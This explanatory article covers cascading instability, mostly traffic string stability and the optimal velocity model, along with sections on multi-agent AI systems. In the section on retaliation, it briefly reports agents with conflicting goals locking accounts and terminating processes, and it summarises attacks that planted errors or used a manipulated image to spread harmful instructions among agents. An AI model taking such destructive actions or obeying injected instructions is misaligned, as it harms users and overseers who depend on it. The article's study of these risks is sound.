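# Cascading instability in multi-agent systems: how one participant's small change can bring down the whole

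## What it means for a small change to bring down a system

A line of cars is travelling at 100 km/h on a single-lane road when the first driver taps the brake and slows by 5 km/h. The driver behind sees the gap closing and brakes too. If each driver slows by slightly less than the one ahead, the disturbance fades and people further back never notice it. The last car stops only if drivers on the whole slow by more than the car in front of them did, and the line is long enough for the excess to build up. Even a 10% excess per driver is enough. The second car then slows by 5.5 km/h, only 0.5 km/h more than the first, which its driver would barely notice, but the 32nd car behind the leader stops.

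Cascading instability occurs when one participant in a connected system departs slightly from normal behaviour, others react, and the effects grow until the system stops working. Blackouts on power grids are the usual example outside traffic. Groups of AI programs that hand work to one another are among the newest examples.

An agent is any participant that observes others and acts, such as a driver, a trader, a server or an AI program. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (a neural network trained to produce text) processes messages, selects actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser. When all the cars cruise at 100 km/h with steady gaps, they are in equilibrium, a state that persists as long as no agent departs from it. The tap on the brake is a deviation, which is one agent's departure from its equilibrium behaviour.

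### Gain

Whether the slowdown dies out depends on gain, the size of the deviation an agent passes on divided by the size of the one it received. A driver who slows by 5.5 km/h when the car ahead slows by 5 has a gain of 1.1. Gains multiply along a chain, so a deviation of size $d$ becomes $g^n d$ after $n$ agents with gain $g$. Over 20 steps, a gain of 0.9 leaves about 12% of the original deviation, a gain of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a gain of 1.1 makes it 6.7 times larger. These cases are hard to tell apart from the second car alone, which slows by 4.5, 5 or 5.5 km/h when the first slows by 5.

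Traffic engineers use the same ratio to define a safe line of cars. A chain has string stability when a deviation shrinks as it passes from one agent to the next, and *Adaptive Estimation-Based Safety-Critical Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons* (2023) expresses this condition as a gain below 1.

Some definitions of string stability allow a gain of exactly 1. Under those definitions, as *Assessing Strong String Stability of Constant Spacing Policy under Speed Limit Fluctuations* (2018) points out, a line of cars counts as string stable even if a braking wave travels back through it at full strength forever. But every agent in a real chain also produces small deviations of its own. If these travelled on undiminished, the last vehicle would receive their sum, which grows without limit as the chain gets longer. *About string stability of a vehicle chain with unidirectional controller* (2018)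 therefore requires an influence that strictly decreases along the chain. Suppose each of 20 agents adds one unit of deviation, all in the same direction. The last agent receives 20 units at a gain of 1 and 57 units at 1.1. At 0.9 it receives just under 9, and the total never exceeds 10 however many agents join. Designers should therefore aim for a gain far enough below 1 to allow for measurement error.

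Not every agent has to meet that standard, because what matters for the end of the chain is the product. Nineteen drivers with a gain of 1.1 multiply a slowdown by 6.1. Put among them one driver who passes on only 15% of what arrives, and the product for all twenty falls to 0.92. What lets that driver do it is headroom: spare capacity, time or distance that lets an agent absorb a disturbance without passing it on. On the road it is a long gap, which the driver can allow to shrink while barely slowing. (The cars just ahead of that driver may still have had an unpleasant time.)

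Whether a deviation grows also depends on topology, the pattern of who receives whose output. A single lane is a chain, the simplest topology. Suppose instead that the agents are arranged in layers of three, and each agent adds up the outputs of all three agents in the previous layer. If every link passes on half of a deviation, a deviation shared by a whole layer grows by a factor of 1.5 at every layer, even though each link alone would shrink it.

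### An equilibrium that exists and one that survives

Cruising at 100 km/h is an equilibrium for the cars whatever their gain is, so finding an equilibrium does very little to help a designer predict what happens after a driver taps the brake. A marble balanced on an upturned bowl and a marble at the bottom of a bowl are both at rest, but only the second returns to its place after a nudge.

LibreTexts' *Notions of Stability* gives the textbook definition of a stable equilibrium, which has two conditions. First, for any distance from the equilibrium, however small, there must be a range of starting points from which the system never strays further than that distance. Second, the system must eventually return to the equilibrium if it starts close enough to it. An equilibrium that meets only the first condition is marginally stable, like a marble on a carpet, which stays roughly where a nudge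 leaves it.

Connected agents need a further test, because a chain can meet both conditions and still wreck its last member. *Network Systems and String Stability* (2017) distinguishes string stability from eventual settling: every car can return to cruising speed even as the peak of the disturbance grows with each car it passes. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) requires both that each vehicle settles and that the chain does not amplify the lead vehicle's speed changes. Suppose the last car can tolerate a slowdown of 10 km/h and each step along the chain multiplies the slowdown by 1.1. With 20 steps between the first car and the last, the first driver can slow by at most about 1.5 km/h. With 100 steps, the limit is less than a thousandth of a kilometre per hour, so the equilibrium is useless in practice even though it is stable in the textbook sense.

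Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose, and they usually judge a group of agents by its equilibria. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach is too static for AI agents that adapt to one another. They propose modeling the group as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how variables change over time. Those variables can include the agents' strategies.

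### Four routes

A small change can bring down a system through over-reaction, in which each agent responds to a deviation with a larger one of the same kind, even if nothing breaks. In traffic, each driver slows down more than the car ahead did, and experiments on circular tracks showed that this happens even when no one brakes first. Gain, the ratio of the output deviation to the input deviation, fits over-reaction best because both deviations are slowdowns.

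Overload can bring down a system once load passes a threshold. Dobson, in *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, describes a series of failures in which each one weakens the system and makes the next more likely. In many networks this happens because the remaining components take over the load of those that fail, a mechanism that *Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* (2008) includes in its account of blackouts. Suppose five servers share 90 requests a second, 18 each, and each can handle 20. If one fails, the other four must take 22.5 each, which puts them all over the limit. If each could handle 23, the failure would end with the first server. Small deviations are almost no guide to whether a system will fail this way, since the gain can be close to zero until the spare capacity runs out.

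Retaliation can bring down a system even when every component works and there is enough capacity. Agents that cooperate only as long as others do will stop cooperating when another agent defects, or when they mistakenly think it has. The others see this as a defection and stop cooperating too. Hammond and colleagues list military conflict among the possible results of such feedback loops. The evidence for AI agents is thin. 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese press account of a study that the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026, describes agents with conflicting goals that made the conflict worse by locking accounts and terminating processes before they had worked out its source. This at least closely resembles retaliation.

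Language-model agents can also spread instability by copying each other's errors. One agent writes a false statement, the next builds on it as fact, and a third receives a conclusion in which the original mistake is hard to see. This can happen when the receiving agent has spare capacity and no grievance, and it may be following its instructions. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) measures this spread with a score for hallucination, the production of false or unsupported content. Its propagation measure is positive when the score rises from one agent to the next and negative when it falls. Zero means the score is unchanged, which corresponds to a gain of 1.

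A single number may be too coarse for text, because an agent can receive one kind of error and pass on another. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each agent a small table of gains across four kinds of error, including factual error and irrelevance to the task. The researchers multiplied these tables along the path the messages took and compared the result with the whole group's behavior on held-out questions. The predicted ranking of conditions, from most to least susceptible, had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a direct fit from the first input to the final output. The logic of the car line therefore carries over to language-model agents, at least for ranking, though the predicted sizes were less reliable than their order.

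How bad the copying gets is less settled. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one small error among collaborating agents and report widespread failure. When Yu and colleagues gave one agent a factual error, the group's accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. These results need not conflict, because Xie and colleagues were building an attack, whereas Yu and colleagues averaged over six ways of organising the agents. The average drop can be small even if a single error does a lot of damage in a few of those six.

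### Failures that do not spread

In a common-cause failure, many agents fail together because the same thing acted on each of them. If twenty drivers brake because they have all driven into the same bank of fog, the road fills with stopped cars, but no driver's braking caused another's. IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure* reproduces the international standard's wording for the drilling industry: "these failures are not consequences of each other".

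The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Cutting the connections between agents stops a cascade by any of the four routes but does not protect the agents from a shared cause such as fog. Adding a backup for a component helps much less when the same cause will disable the backup too. Language-model agents are exposed to this problem because so many run on the same few models. In 冷眸's account of the Anthropic study, agents built on one base model made much the same choices at critical points, and choices that were sensible for each agent congested their shared system.

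Using the same models and tasks, Yu and colleagues compared a factual error given to one agent with an error in the input that all the agents shared. The shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, compared with 2 to 4 points for the error given to one agent. When the agents were organised as a mesh, the shared error lowered one model's accuracy from 38% to 8%. An observer who saw only the final answers could easily have mistaken that drop for a cascade. A common cause and a cascade can also occur together, since a common cause may disable several agents at once and the survivors then fail from overload. Telling the two apart in practice requires timing information and controlled tests.

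### Where the concern stands in work on AI

The most thorough survey of the subject for AI is still the one by Hammond and colleagues, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. They describe three kinds of failure: miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, in which agents cooperate when they ought to compete. They list seven risk factors for these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or capabilities that appear only in the group) and multi-agent security. Cascades belong mainly under network effects and destabilising dynamics.

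Hammond and colleagues use "network effects" to mean that minor changes in the agents, or in who is connected to whom, can dramatically change the behaviour of the whole group. In their experiment, GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, repeatedly rewrote each of 100 news articles in different styles and answered ten factual questions about the article after every rewrite. It got about 96% right at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite, losing roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. Nobody had planted an error, but each rewrite added new errors and kept most of the old ones. This accumulation is why a gain of 1 is unsafe. Current models are far stronger, so the pattern is more informative than the figures. Hammond and colleagues also cite a 2024 demonstration by Gu and colleagues, in which one manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a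 million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size.

The taxonomy's "network effects" heading also includes changes in the connections themselves, as when a developer's update accidentally links or cuts off a vast number of applications, and the correlated failures of agents that share a model. The latter are common-cause failures, so anyone using the taxonomy to diagnose an incident has to split "network effects" in two before choosing a remedy.

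Destabilising dynamics arise when systems that adapt to one another produce dangerous feedback loops and unpredictability. The leading example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and trading volume was almost eight times that of the same time the day before. Hammond and colleagues describe algorithmic traders caught in a feedback loop, but add that later studies found high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash rather than caused it. They also note that in such events many agents may sell at once because they follow the same signal, so even the standard example may be partly a shared reaction rather than a cascade. Destabilising dynamics also include agents that cycle endlessly without settling, abrupt shifts after a small outside change such as the arrival of new agents, and chaos, in which tiny differences at the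 start lead to entirely different outcomes. Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the frontier AI systems of the time, and most of the research available to them used small, abstract games with simple learning programs.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the taxonomy, acknowledged that most of the dynamics in the taxonomy had not yet emerged. The 2026 experiments on copied errors have since measured one route by which a small change can bring down a system, mostly by planting the errors deliberately. The worry has also reached general magazines. Bariach (2026), writing with Harry Law in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argues that building well-behaved AI one model at a time is not enough once agents start to collaborate. The arithmetic of gain supports this, since an agent with a gain of 1.1 shows almost nothing unusual when tested alone.

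## How one braking driver makes a traffic jam

Drivers can have a gain above 1 without driving badly, because they react late. For example, two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, one second apart, when the first driver slows to 95 km/h. *Traffic Dynamics*, an early study of how cars follow one another, put the lag before the next driver responds at about 1.5 seconds. If the second driver slows in the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap will have shrunk by 2.1 m.

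The effect of losing 2.1 m depends on the gap the driver wants. If drivers judge gaps in seconds, they accept a shorter distance at a lower speed. On a quiet road, a driver four seconds behind accepts 5.6 m less at 95 km/h than at 100, so after losing 2.1 m the driver only has to match the speed of the car ahead. A driver one second behind accepts only 1.4 m less and is now 0.7 m too close. To regain that distance, the driver has to go slower than the car ahead for a while, for example at 94 km/h for two and a half seconds. The third driver then faces a drop of 6 km/h instead of 5, loses 2.5 m before reacting, and has to brake even harder.

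Helbing and Moussaid (2008), in *Analytical Calculation of Critical Perturbation Amplitudes and Critical Densities*, describe the same mechanism in general terms. Drivers avoid accidents by over-reacting to make up for their delay, which can enlarge a small disturbance until free traffic breaks down. Each driver is correcting a gap that really is too short, so none of them is careless. *Traffic Dynamics* concluded from the measured lag and strength of drivers' responses that people ordinarily drive "on the verge of instability".

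### Why the jam moves backwards and outlives its cause

The slowdown stops growing when cars come to a halt, because nobody can slow down any further. Cars then pass through the jam, joining at the back and leaving at the front, so the jam moves backwards along the road.

The front edge of the jam moves backward at a speed equal to the spacing between stopped cars divided by the delay between one driver's start and the next. If stopped cars stand 7 m apart, measured from one front bumper to the next, and each driver sets off 1.25 seconds after the one ahead, the edge retreats 7 m every 1.25 seconds, or about 20 km/h. Helbing and Moussaid's model gives the same ratio. Neither quantity depends on what caused the jam or how long it is, so jams on different roads move at similar speeds. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2024) gives the range in earlier research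 as 10 to 20 km/h, depending on the place.

The speed of a jam's back edge depends on how fast cars arrive, so the jam can lengthen or shorten as it travels. It lasts as long as cars reach the back at least as fast as they leave the front. If 2,000 cars an hour reach the back and 1,800 leave the front, the jam gains 200 cars an hour, and it can keep growing after the driver who braked has left the road. In Helbing and Moussaid's model, the flow out of a jam is always lower than the most the road could carry before the jam, because drivers set off one after another. If a lane was running near its maximum, cars therefore join the jam faster than they can leave it. Traffic at the same average density can have either of two flows, depending on whether a jam has already formed.

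### Jams on a circular track

*Traffic jams without bottlenecks* (Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment that did not start with a driver braking. In Japan, 22 cars drove around a flat circular track, 230 m round and without ramps, while a 360-degree camera filmed them from the centre. The cars began almost evenly spaced at about 30 km/h. The drivers were told only to follow the car ahead safely and to try to keep up their cruising speed. Each car had 10.5 m of track, which left perhaps 6 or 7 m of clear road in front of each driver.

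Traffic flowed freely for a while. Then small differences in the gaps between cars appeared and grew, until several drivers had to stop completely. A picture taken three minutes after the first shows five cars in a jam. Cars outside the jam moved at about 40 km/h, while the jam moved backwards at roughly 20 km/h and stayed the same size. Jams in aerial observations of a real highway from 1967 moved backwards at about the same speed.

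Reports differ slightly on how long the first jam took to form. *Detailed Data of Traffic Jam Experiment*, by Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues from the same group, gives a range of a few minutes to about ten for two runs, one with 22 cars and one with 23. A later paper, *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (2009), gives roughly ten minutes. The three-minute figure may therefore not be measured from the start of the session.

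With 20 cars, no jam formed. In the run with 23, one slow driver dissolved the jam, but it soon came back. Clearing a jam leaves the track just as crowded as before, and the next fluctuation can start another. (An American team later repeated the experiment and used one automated car to dissolve the waves.)

The 22-car run also shows that early signs of trouble can disappear before a jam forms. Nakayama and colleagues describe dense patches that came and went at first. All the cars then moved fast and evenly for a while, and the jam developed from that smooth flow. They suggest that a jam needs a dense stretch of some length, because a sparse patch, where a driver has room ahead, interrupts its growth.

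The experiment is limited as evidence about real roads. Sugiyama and colleagues used a model to choose a number of cars at which traffic should be unstable, and they acknowledge that the speed and spacing seem demanding for the drivers. On a circular track, each wave also returns to the drivers who started it, whereas on a straight road it moves away from them. The experiment shows that a jam can form without an obstacle or unusual braking, but not how often motorway jams begin that way.

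### The density at which free flow gives way

Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, looked for the threshold by varying the number of cars. In December 2009 they removed the pitching mound and artificial turf from the Nagoya Dome, an indoor baseball stadium, and marked out a circular track 314 m around. Over 19 sessions, 52 students took turns driving, with between 10 and 40 cars of the same model on the track. The researchers told them to drive safely in their own manner at a target speed of 30 km/h. A laser scanner recorded each car's position about five times a second.

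Traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars, and jams formed with 28 or more, so the critical density lay between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre. The results from the smaller track agree with this range. On its 230 m, 20 cars is 0.087 per metre and 22 is 0.096. Going from 25 cars to 28 shortens the average spacing only from 12.6 m to 11.2 m, a change drivers would hardly notice.

On a full road, drivers have no spare room to absorb a tap on the brake, so the disturbance grows instead of fading as it would on an empty road. The density at which this happens depends on speed. Tadaki and colleagues compare their result with an expressway where cars average 120 km/h in free flow and the critical density is about 25 cars per kilometre, or one car every 40 m. Free traffic in the dome moved at about 40 km/h. If drivers going three times as fast need three times the room, the dome's threshold corresponds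 to 27 to 30 cars per kilometre on the expressway, close to the critical density there.

The threshold is less certain than it looks. The evidence for free flow below it comes from one session with 25 cars and four warm-up sessions with 10 to 12. Tadaki and colleagues also left five sessions from the first day out of the main analysis, including sessions with 30, 35 and 40 cars, because speeds that day did not vary more as the track filled up, which they attributed to extremely cautious driving. That is a fair reason to exclude the sessions from an estimate of how normal drivers behave, but they also show that drivers on the same track kept their speeds fairly even at densities that produced jams the next day. So the critical density depends on the drivers' habits as well as the road, and a different group of drivers could change it.

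### When only a large disturbance is dangerous

In the sessions with 28 to 30 cars, Tadaki and colleagues found both free and jammed flow at the same density. Physicists call free flow in this range metastable, meaning that it survives small disturbances but not larger ones. The more cars there are on the road, the smaller the disturbance needed to cause a jam.

Helbing and Moussaid worked out how high the rim is for a deliberately simple model. Each driver on a circular road aims for full speed if the distance to the car ahead exceeds a safe distance, and otherwise aims to stop. When every distance is above the safe one, all the cars accelerate to full speed and the disturbance vanishes. A jam can therefore start only if the disturbance pushes at least one car closer than the safe distance. With a safe distance of 40 m and cars 60 m apart, it has to use up more than 20 m of somebody's spacing.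 With cars 42 m apart, just over 2 m might do. (These are minimum sizes, and a slightly larger disturbance can still fade.)

Helbing and Moussaid summarise earlier simulations with a more realistic model, which showed four ranges of traffic density. Below a first critical density, every disturbance dies out. Above it, a large enough disturbance causes a jam, and the disturbance needed to cause one shrinks as the road fills. Above a second critical density, any disturbance grows. At very high densities, traffic is slow but stable again. The dome session with 40 cars did run slowly and evenly, but it is weak evidence for this last range because it took place on the day of the cautious drivers.

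In the metastable range, a hard stop may cause a jam even when a tap on the brake does not. The outcome also depends on the traffic that the disturbance meets, as two jams on the A5 motorway in Germany show. Kerner, Koller and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Features of Spontaneous and Induced Traffic Breakdowns in Free Flow*, report that on 22 March 2001 a jam moved back past an on-ramp and left lasting congestion there. On 23 June 1998, another jam passed the same ramp and left none. They infer that the flow at the ramp in 1998 was below the minimum at which a breakdown can persist.

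### Drivers or bottlenecks?

On real motorways, congestion tends to appear in the same places. *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018) reports that stop-and-go traffic usually occurs at lane drops and where drivers change lanes near merges and exits. Researchers disagree about whether these places cause jams or only reveal an instability among the drivers.

Sugiyama and colleagues argue that a bottleneck is "only a trigger". It raises the density of cars past the critical value, and the drivers' reactions then create the jam. Their evidence is the circular track, where they set the density directly and jams appeared without any bottleneck.

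Boris Kerner, a physicist at the University of Duisburg-Essen, considers bottlenecks central to how congestion starts. His three-phase theory divides traffic into free flow, synchronized flow, and moving jams. Synchronized flow is congested traffic whose front edge stays at the bottleneck while cars drive out of it. *Failure of classical traffic flow theories* (2016) defines a breakdown as a change from free to synchronized flow at a bottleneck. A disturbance there triggers the change if it is large enough and otherwise decays.

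The evidence for this side comes from a study by Kerner and colleagues of more than 160 breakdowns at on-ramps and off-ramps on German motorways between 1996 and 2014. In their data, disturbances set off breakdowns only at bottlenecks. Most of the breakdowns developed in a similar way. Lorries bunch together, and cars pull out to pass them, which crowds the faster lanes. Unlike a jam, the crowded patch travels forwards with the lorries, at about 85 to 88 km/h, and it usually does no harm. At a ramp, however, merging cars already slow traffic a little, and when the patch arrives, the combined slowdown is sometimes large enough to start a breakdown. On 15 April 1996, such patches passed one on-ramp without consequence from 6:00 until 6:38, and traffic broke down at 6:39.

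Kerner and colleagues also estimated how the probability of a breakdown rises with the flow $q$ of vehicles per hour across all three lanes:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(q_P - q)/s}}$$

At one on-ramp the best fit was $q_P = 6800$ and $s = 456$, which gives a breakdown probability of 50% at 6,800 vehicles an hour, about 12% at 5,900 and about 88% at 7,700. These percentages are probably too high for an ordinary day, because every data set in the sample contained a breakdown. The shape of the curve matters more than the exact values. Breakdown becomes gradually more likely as flow rises, with no single flow at which the road fails, as one would expect if free flow is metastable and the disturbances arriving at the ramp vary in size.

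The account's evidence on lane changes is weaker. The road detectors recorded one-minute averages, so Kerner and colleagues could not see individual cars merging or changing lanes. They reproduced those steps in a simulation built on three-phase theory. The simulation shows that the theory can explain the pattern, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

### Whether the two sides conflict

Sugiyama's and Kerner's accounts mostly do not conflict about where breakdowns happen. If a bottleneck raises density past a critical value, breakdowns will cluster at bottlenecks, so the German data fit Sugiyama's account as well as Kerner's. Kerner's three-phase theory makes a breakdown far more probable at a bottleneck but still possible elsewhere. The two groups also studied different events, since Sugiyama's group studied a jam that moves backwards around a track and Kerner's studied a queue whose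 front stays at a ramp.

The classical account and three-phase theory disagree about what grows. In the classical account, each driver who reacts late enlarges the slowdown. *Microscopic Theory of Traffic Flow Instability Governing Traffic Breakdown at Highway Bottlenecks* (2015) instead traces breakdown to an instability in which a small increase in speed grows inside slow traffic and restores free flow. On this view, a slow patch at a ramp normally clears itself, and traffic breaks down when it fails to clear. *Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) calls three-phase theory "incommensurable" with all earlier traffic theories. That seems overstated, since both accounts hold that free traffic can survive a small disturbance and break down after a larger one, and Kerner himself co-wrote the earlier simulations that Helbing and Moussaid built on.

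The classical account has more trouble explaining how waves grow. A constant gain above 1 would make the growth accelerate along the line, but in experiments with lines of cars in China, variation in speed rose quickly over the first cars and then more slowly. *Theoretical investigation, simulation and empirical analysis of the growth pattern* (2018) found the same pattern along the US 101 freeway and concludes that the instability in traditional models is questionable. One alternative is that random variations by many drivers accumulate. If each driver passes on the incoming variation unchanged (a gain of 1) and adds an independent variation of similar size, the typical total grows with the square root of the number of drivers, so doubling it takes four times as many drivers. A bottleneck is still not a necessary cause, since the variation comes from the drivers, but a fixed gain of 1.1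 per driver is probably too simple to describe a long line of real cars.

Newer data show how common the waves are, but not what starts them. Ji and colleagues used 47 hours of recordings from I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of motorway near Nashville, to trace waves that formed, travelled for miles, split, merged and faded. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) used four-hour morning recordings made between May and July 2024 and found stop-and-go waves on every day it analysed. Its 500,000 vehicle paths are virtual, computed from measured traffic speeds, so they cannot show which driver's braking began a wave.

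Ji and colleagues report a consensus that waves can form with or without an explicit disturbance, but they judge the data still insufficient to establish statistically how waves begin. Answering that question would require records of individual cars and lane changes in the minutes before many breakdowns, both at ramps and on equally dense stretches far from any ramp. Such stretches are hard to find because roads usually fill up first at ramps.

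## Calculating whether a deviation fades or grows

The researchers in the Nagoya Dome found the critical density by adding cars until traffic jammed. A designer needs to know whether a deviation will fade or grow before building the system. For a line of cars, a short algebraic calculation gives the answer.

Chandler, Herman and Montroll introduced the method in 1958, in *Traffic Dynamics*. They described mathematically how one driver responds to the car ahead, then calculated when a long line of such drivers becomes unstable. In their model, each driver accelerates, after a lag, in proportion to the difference in speed between the two cars. The line is unstable if the lag multiplied by the constant of proportionality exceeds one-half. With their measured lag of 1.5 seconds and a constant of about 0.37 per second, the product is 0.56, just over the limit. At those values, even the fastest-growing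 ripple gets only about 3% larger with each car.

### Gain in the optimal velocity model

In 1995 Masako Bando and colleagues proposed a rule that is even simpler to analyse, the optimal velocity model. Each driver has a target speed that depends on the gap to the car ahead, and accelerates in proportion to the difference between the target and the current speed:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,[V(\text{gap}) - \text{speed}]$$

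The function $V$ gives the target speed for each gap, and the sensitivity $a$ describes how quickly the driver adjusts to that speed. If the target stays fixed, a driver with $a = 1$ per second removes about 63% of the difference between actual and target speed in one second, and a driver with $a = 2$ per second does so in half a second.

The other quantity that matters is $V'$, the slope of $V$, which is how much the target speed changes per metre of gap. For a driver who keeps a constant time gap, $V'$ is 1 divided by that time, so a time gap of 1.25 seconds gives a $V'$ of 0.8 per second.

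Suppose that all the cars are cruising with equal gaps. Then the leader moves a small distance $\lambda$ away from where it would have been, and the follower moves a distance $\xi$ away from where it would have been. The gap changes by $\lambda - \xi$, so the target speed changes by about $V'(\lambda - \xi)$. This step is the linearisation. It replaces the curve $V$ with a straight line of the same slope, which is accurate as long as the changes are small. The follower's deviation then obeys

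$$\ddot{\xi} = a\,[V'(\lambda - \xi) - \dot{\xi}]$$

where one dot means speed and two dots mean acceleration.

Any small disturbance, including a tap on the brake, is a sum of regular ripples in speed, some quick and some slow. In a linear system the ripples do not affect one another, so it is enough to find the gain for each one separately. Let the leader's ripple have frequency $\omega$, which means that it repeats every $2\pi/\omega$ seconds. The follower settles into the same rhythm, with a delay and with a ripple of a different size. Putting $\lambda = e^{i\omega t}$ and $\xi = G e^{i\omega t}$ into the equation gives

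$$G = \frac{aV'}{aV' - \omega^2 + ia\omega}$$

The gain is the size of this complex number:

$$g(\omega) = \frac{aV'}{\sqrt{(aV' - \omega^2)^2 + a^2\omega^2}}$$

In *Analysis of Optimal Velocity Model with Explicit Delay*, Bando, Hasebe and colleagues derive the same formula with an additional term for reaction time, which is zero here.

The expression under the square root equals $a^2V'^2 + \omega^2(a^2 - 2aV' + \omega^2)$. The gain is above 1 exactly when the bracket is negative. For very slow ripples $\omega^2$ is negligible, so the bracket is negative if $V'$ is greater than $a/2$. If $V'$ is at most $a/2$, the bracket is positive at every frequency above zero and every ripple shrinks. The condition for string stability is therefore

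$$V' \le \frac{a}{2}$$

The condition resembles the 1958 rule, in which the strength of the response times the lag could not exceed one-half. The limit is still one-half, but the strength of the response is now $V'$, and the time the driver takes to adjust, $1/a$, replaces the lag. For drivers who keep a constant time gap, *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives a version that is easier to remember: the time gap must be at least twice the adjustment time.

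Engineers' general criterion is a gain below 1 at every positive frequency, as in *Experimental study and modeling of the lower-level controller of automated vehicle* (2022). Zero frequency is excluded because it represents a permanent change, not a ripple. If the leader permanently slows by 5 km/h, every follower must eventually slow by 5 km/h too, so the gain is exactly 1. Very slow ripples have gains close to 1 for the same reason, even in a well-designed line, so a safety margin below 1 is possible only for quicker ripples.

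### The densities at which the condition fails

Bando and colleagues fitted the model to Japanese motorways, with $a = 2$ per second and a curve for $V$ that is steepest when the front bumpers of successive cars are 25 m apart. At that spacing $V'$ is 1.44 per second, well above the limit of 1. Calculating from their curve gives a slope above 1 for spacings between about 18 m and 32 m, or 31 to 56 cars per kilometre. The lower density is not far from the critical density of about 25 cars per kilometre on the expressway that Tadaki and colleagues used for comparison.

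The formula also explains why very dense traffic can be slow but steady. At a spacing of 15 m the fitted drivers crawl at about 13 km/h, and $V'$ has fallen to 0.74, so an extra metre no longer lets them go much faster. An extra metre also makes little difference on an open road, since the drivers are already near their top speed. *On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem for and Aw-Rascle's Resurrection* (2008) also concludes that, for realistic curves in general, traffic tends to be unstable at medium densities and stable at low and high ones.

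### A worked example

Take $a = 1$ and $V' = 0.8$ per second, so that drivers keep a time gap of 1.25 seconds and take about a second to adjust their speed. The limit on $V'$ is 0.5, so the line is unstable. The gain is largest at $\omega^2 = aV' - a^2/2 = 0.3$, which corresponds to a ripple that repeats every 11.5 seconds. At that frequency

$$g = \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{(0.8 - 0.3)^2 + 0.3}} = \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{0.55}} \approx 1.08$$

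A gain of 1.08 per car multiplies a ripple by about 4.6 over 20 cars, so a variation of 1 km/h becomes 4.6 km/h. Ripples that repeat in less than about 8 seconds shrink even in this line, because drivers cannot adjust fast enough to copy them.

One remedy is to adjust more quickly. With $a = 2$ the limit on $V'$ rises to 1, and 0.8 is then safe. Another is to respond to relative speed as well as to the gap, by adding a term $k$ times the difference between the leader's speed and the follower's. The same algebra then gives

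$$V' \le \frac{a}{2} + k$$

which also follows from the general condition in Korbmacher and colleagues. With $a = 1$ and $k = 0.4$ the limit is 0.9, so the line is stable. Relative speed helps because it changes as soon as the leader brakes, whereas the gap takes time to shrink.

The table gives the size, in km/h, of a 1 km/h ripple after it has passed from the front of the line through 20 cars. In all three cases $V' = 0.8$.

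| Time for one full ripple | $a = 1$ | $a = 2$ | $a = 1$, with $k = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 1.1 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 25 seconds | 1.7 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 11.5 seconds | 4.6 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 5 seconds | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

A designer who tested only the 5-second ripple would conclude that all three lines were safe. The unstable line even shrinks that ripple more than the line with $a = 2$ does, with a gain of 0.54 per car against 0.64. The test has to cover all the ripple periods the line is likely to meet.

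### Delays and mixed traffic

Bando and colleagues note that a follower's motion lags the leader's by about a second, but they put the physical reaction time of driver and car at only about a tenth of a second. Their model produces the longer lag with no reaction time at all. In the model, the lag comes from how the driver chooses and approaches a target speed, so faster sensors would not remove it. For slow changes, it equals $1/V'$, or 1.25 seconds in the worked example.

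A true delay still reduces stability, and it can make a controller unstable even if it satisfies the condition above. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) automatically adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead. A common type sets the coefficient $k$ equal to $V'$, which satisfies the condition whatever the other values are. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (Tordeux, Lebacque and Lassarre, 2019) shows that, with a delay, such a controller is stable only if the time gap is more than twice the delay. The paper puts the delay of real systems at 0.5 to 1 second, so the gap must be more than 1 to 2 seconds. Manufacturers usually offer settings from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, so the shorter settings may be unstable.

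Tests on real cars support this. Korbmacher and colleagues review a 2020 experiment on seven commercial ACC vehicles, all of which were string unstable at every setting. In a line of eight, a disturbance of 6 mph grew to 19 mph, and the last car slowed to below its system's minimum operating speed. If each of the seven followers amplified the disturbance equally, the gain was about 1.18 per car. But a later collection of experiments found instability at short time gaps and stability at longer ones, as the formula predicts.

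Real traffic is a mixture of different cars. Tordeux and colleagues give a condition for this case, which for the optimal velocity model with constant time gaps $T$ comes down to a sum over all the cars:

$$\sum T\left(T - \frac{2}{a}\right) > 0$$

Each driver in the worked example contributes $1.25 \times (1.25 - 2)$, or about $-0.94$. A driver who is just as slow to adjust but keeps a gap of 4 seconds contributes $4 \times (4 - 2) = 8$, which is enough to offset eight of the others.

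### Why each car can be stable when the line is not

An engineer could test one car from the unstable line and find nothing wrong with it. Put it behind a leader that holds a constant speed, and $\lambda$ is zero, so the follower's equation becomes

$$\ddot{\xi} + a\dot{\xi} + aV'\xi = 0$$

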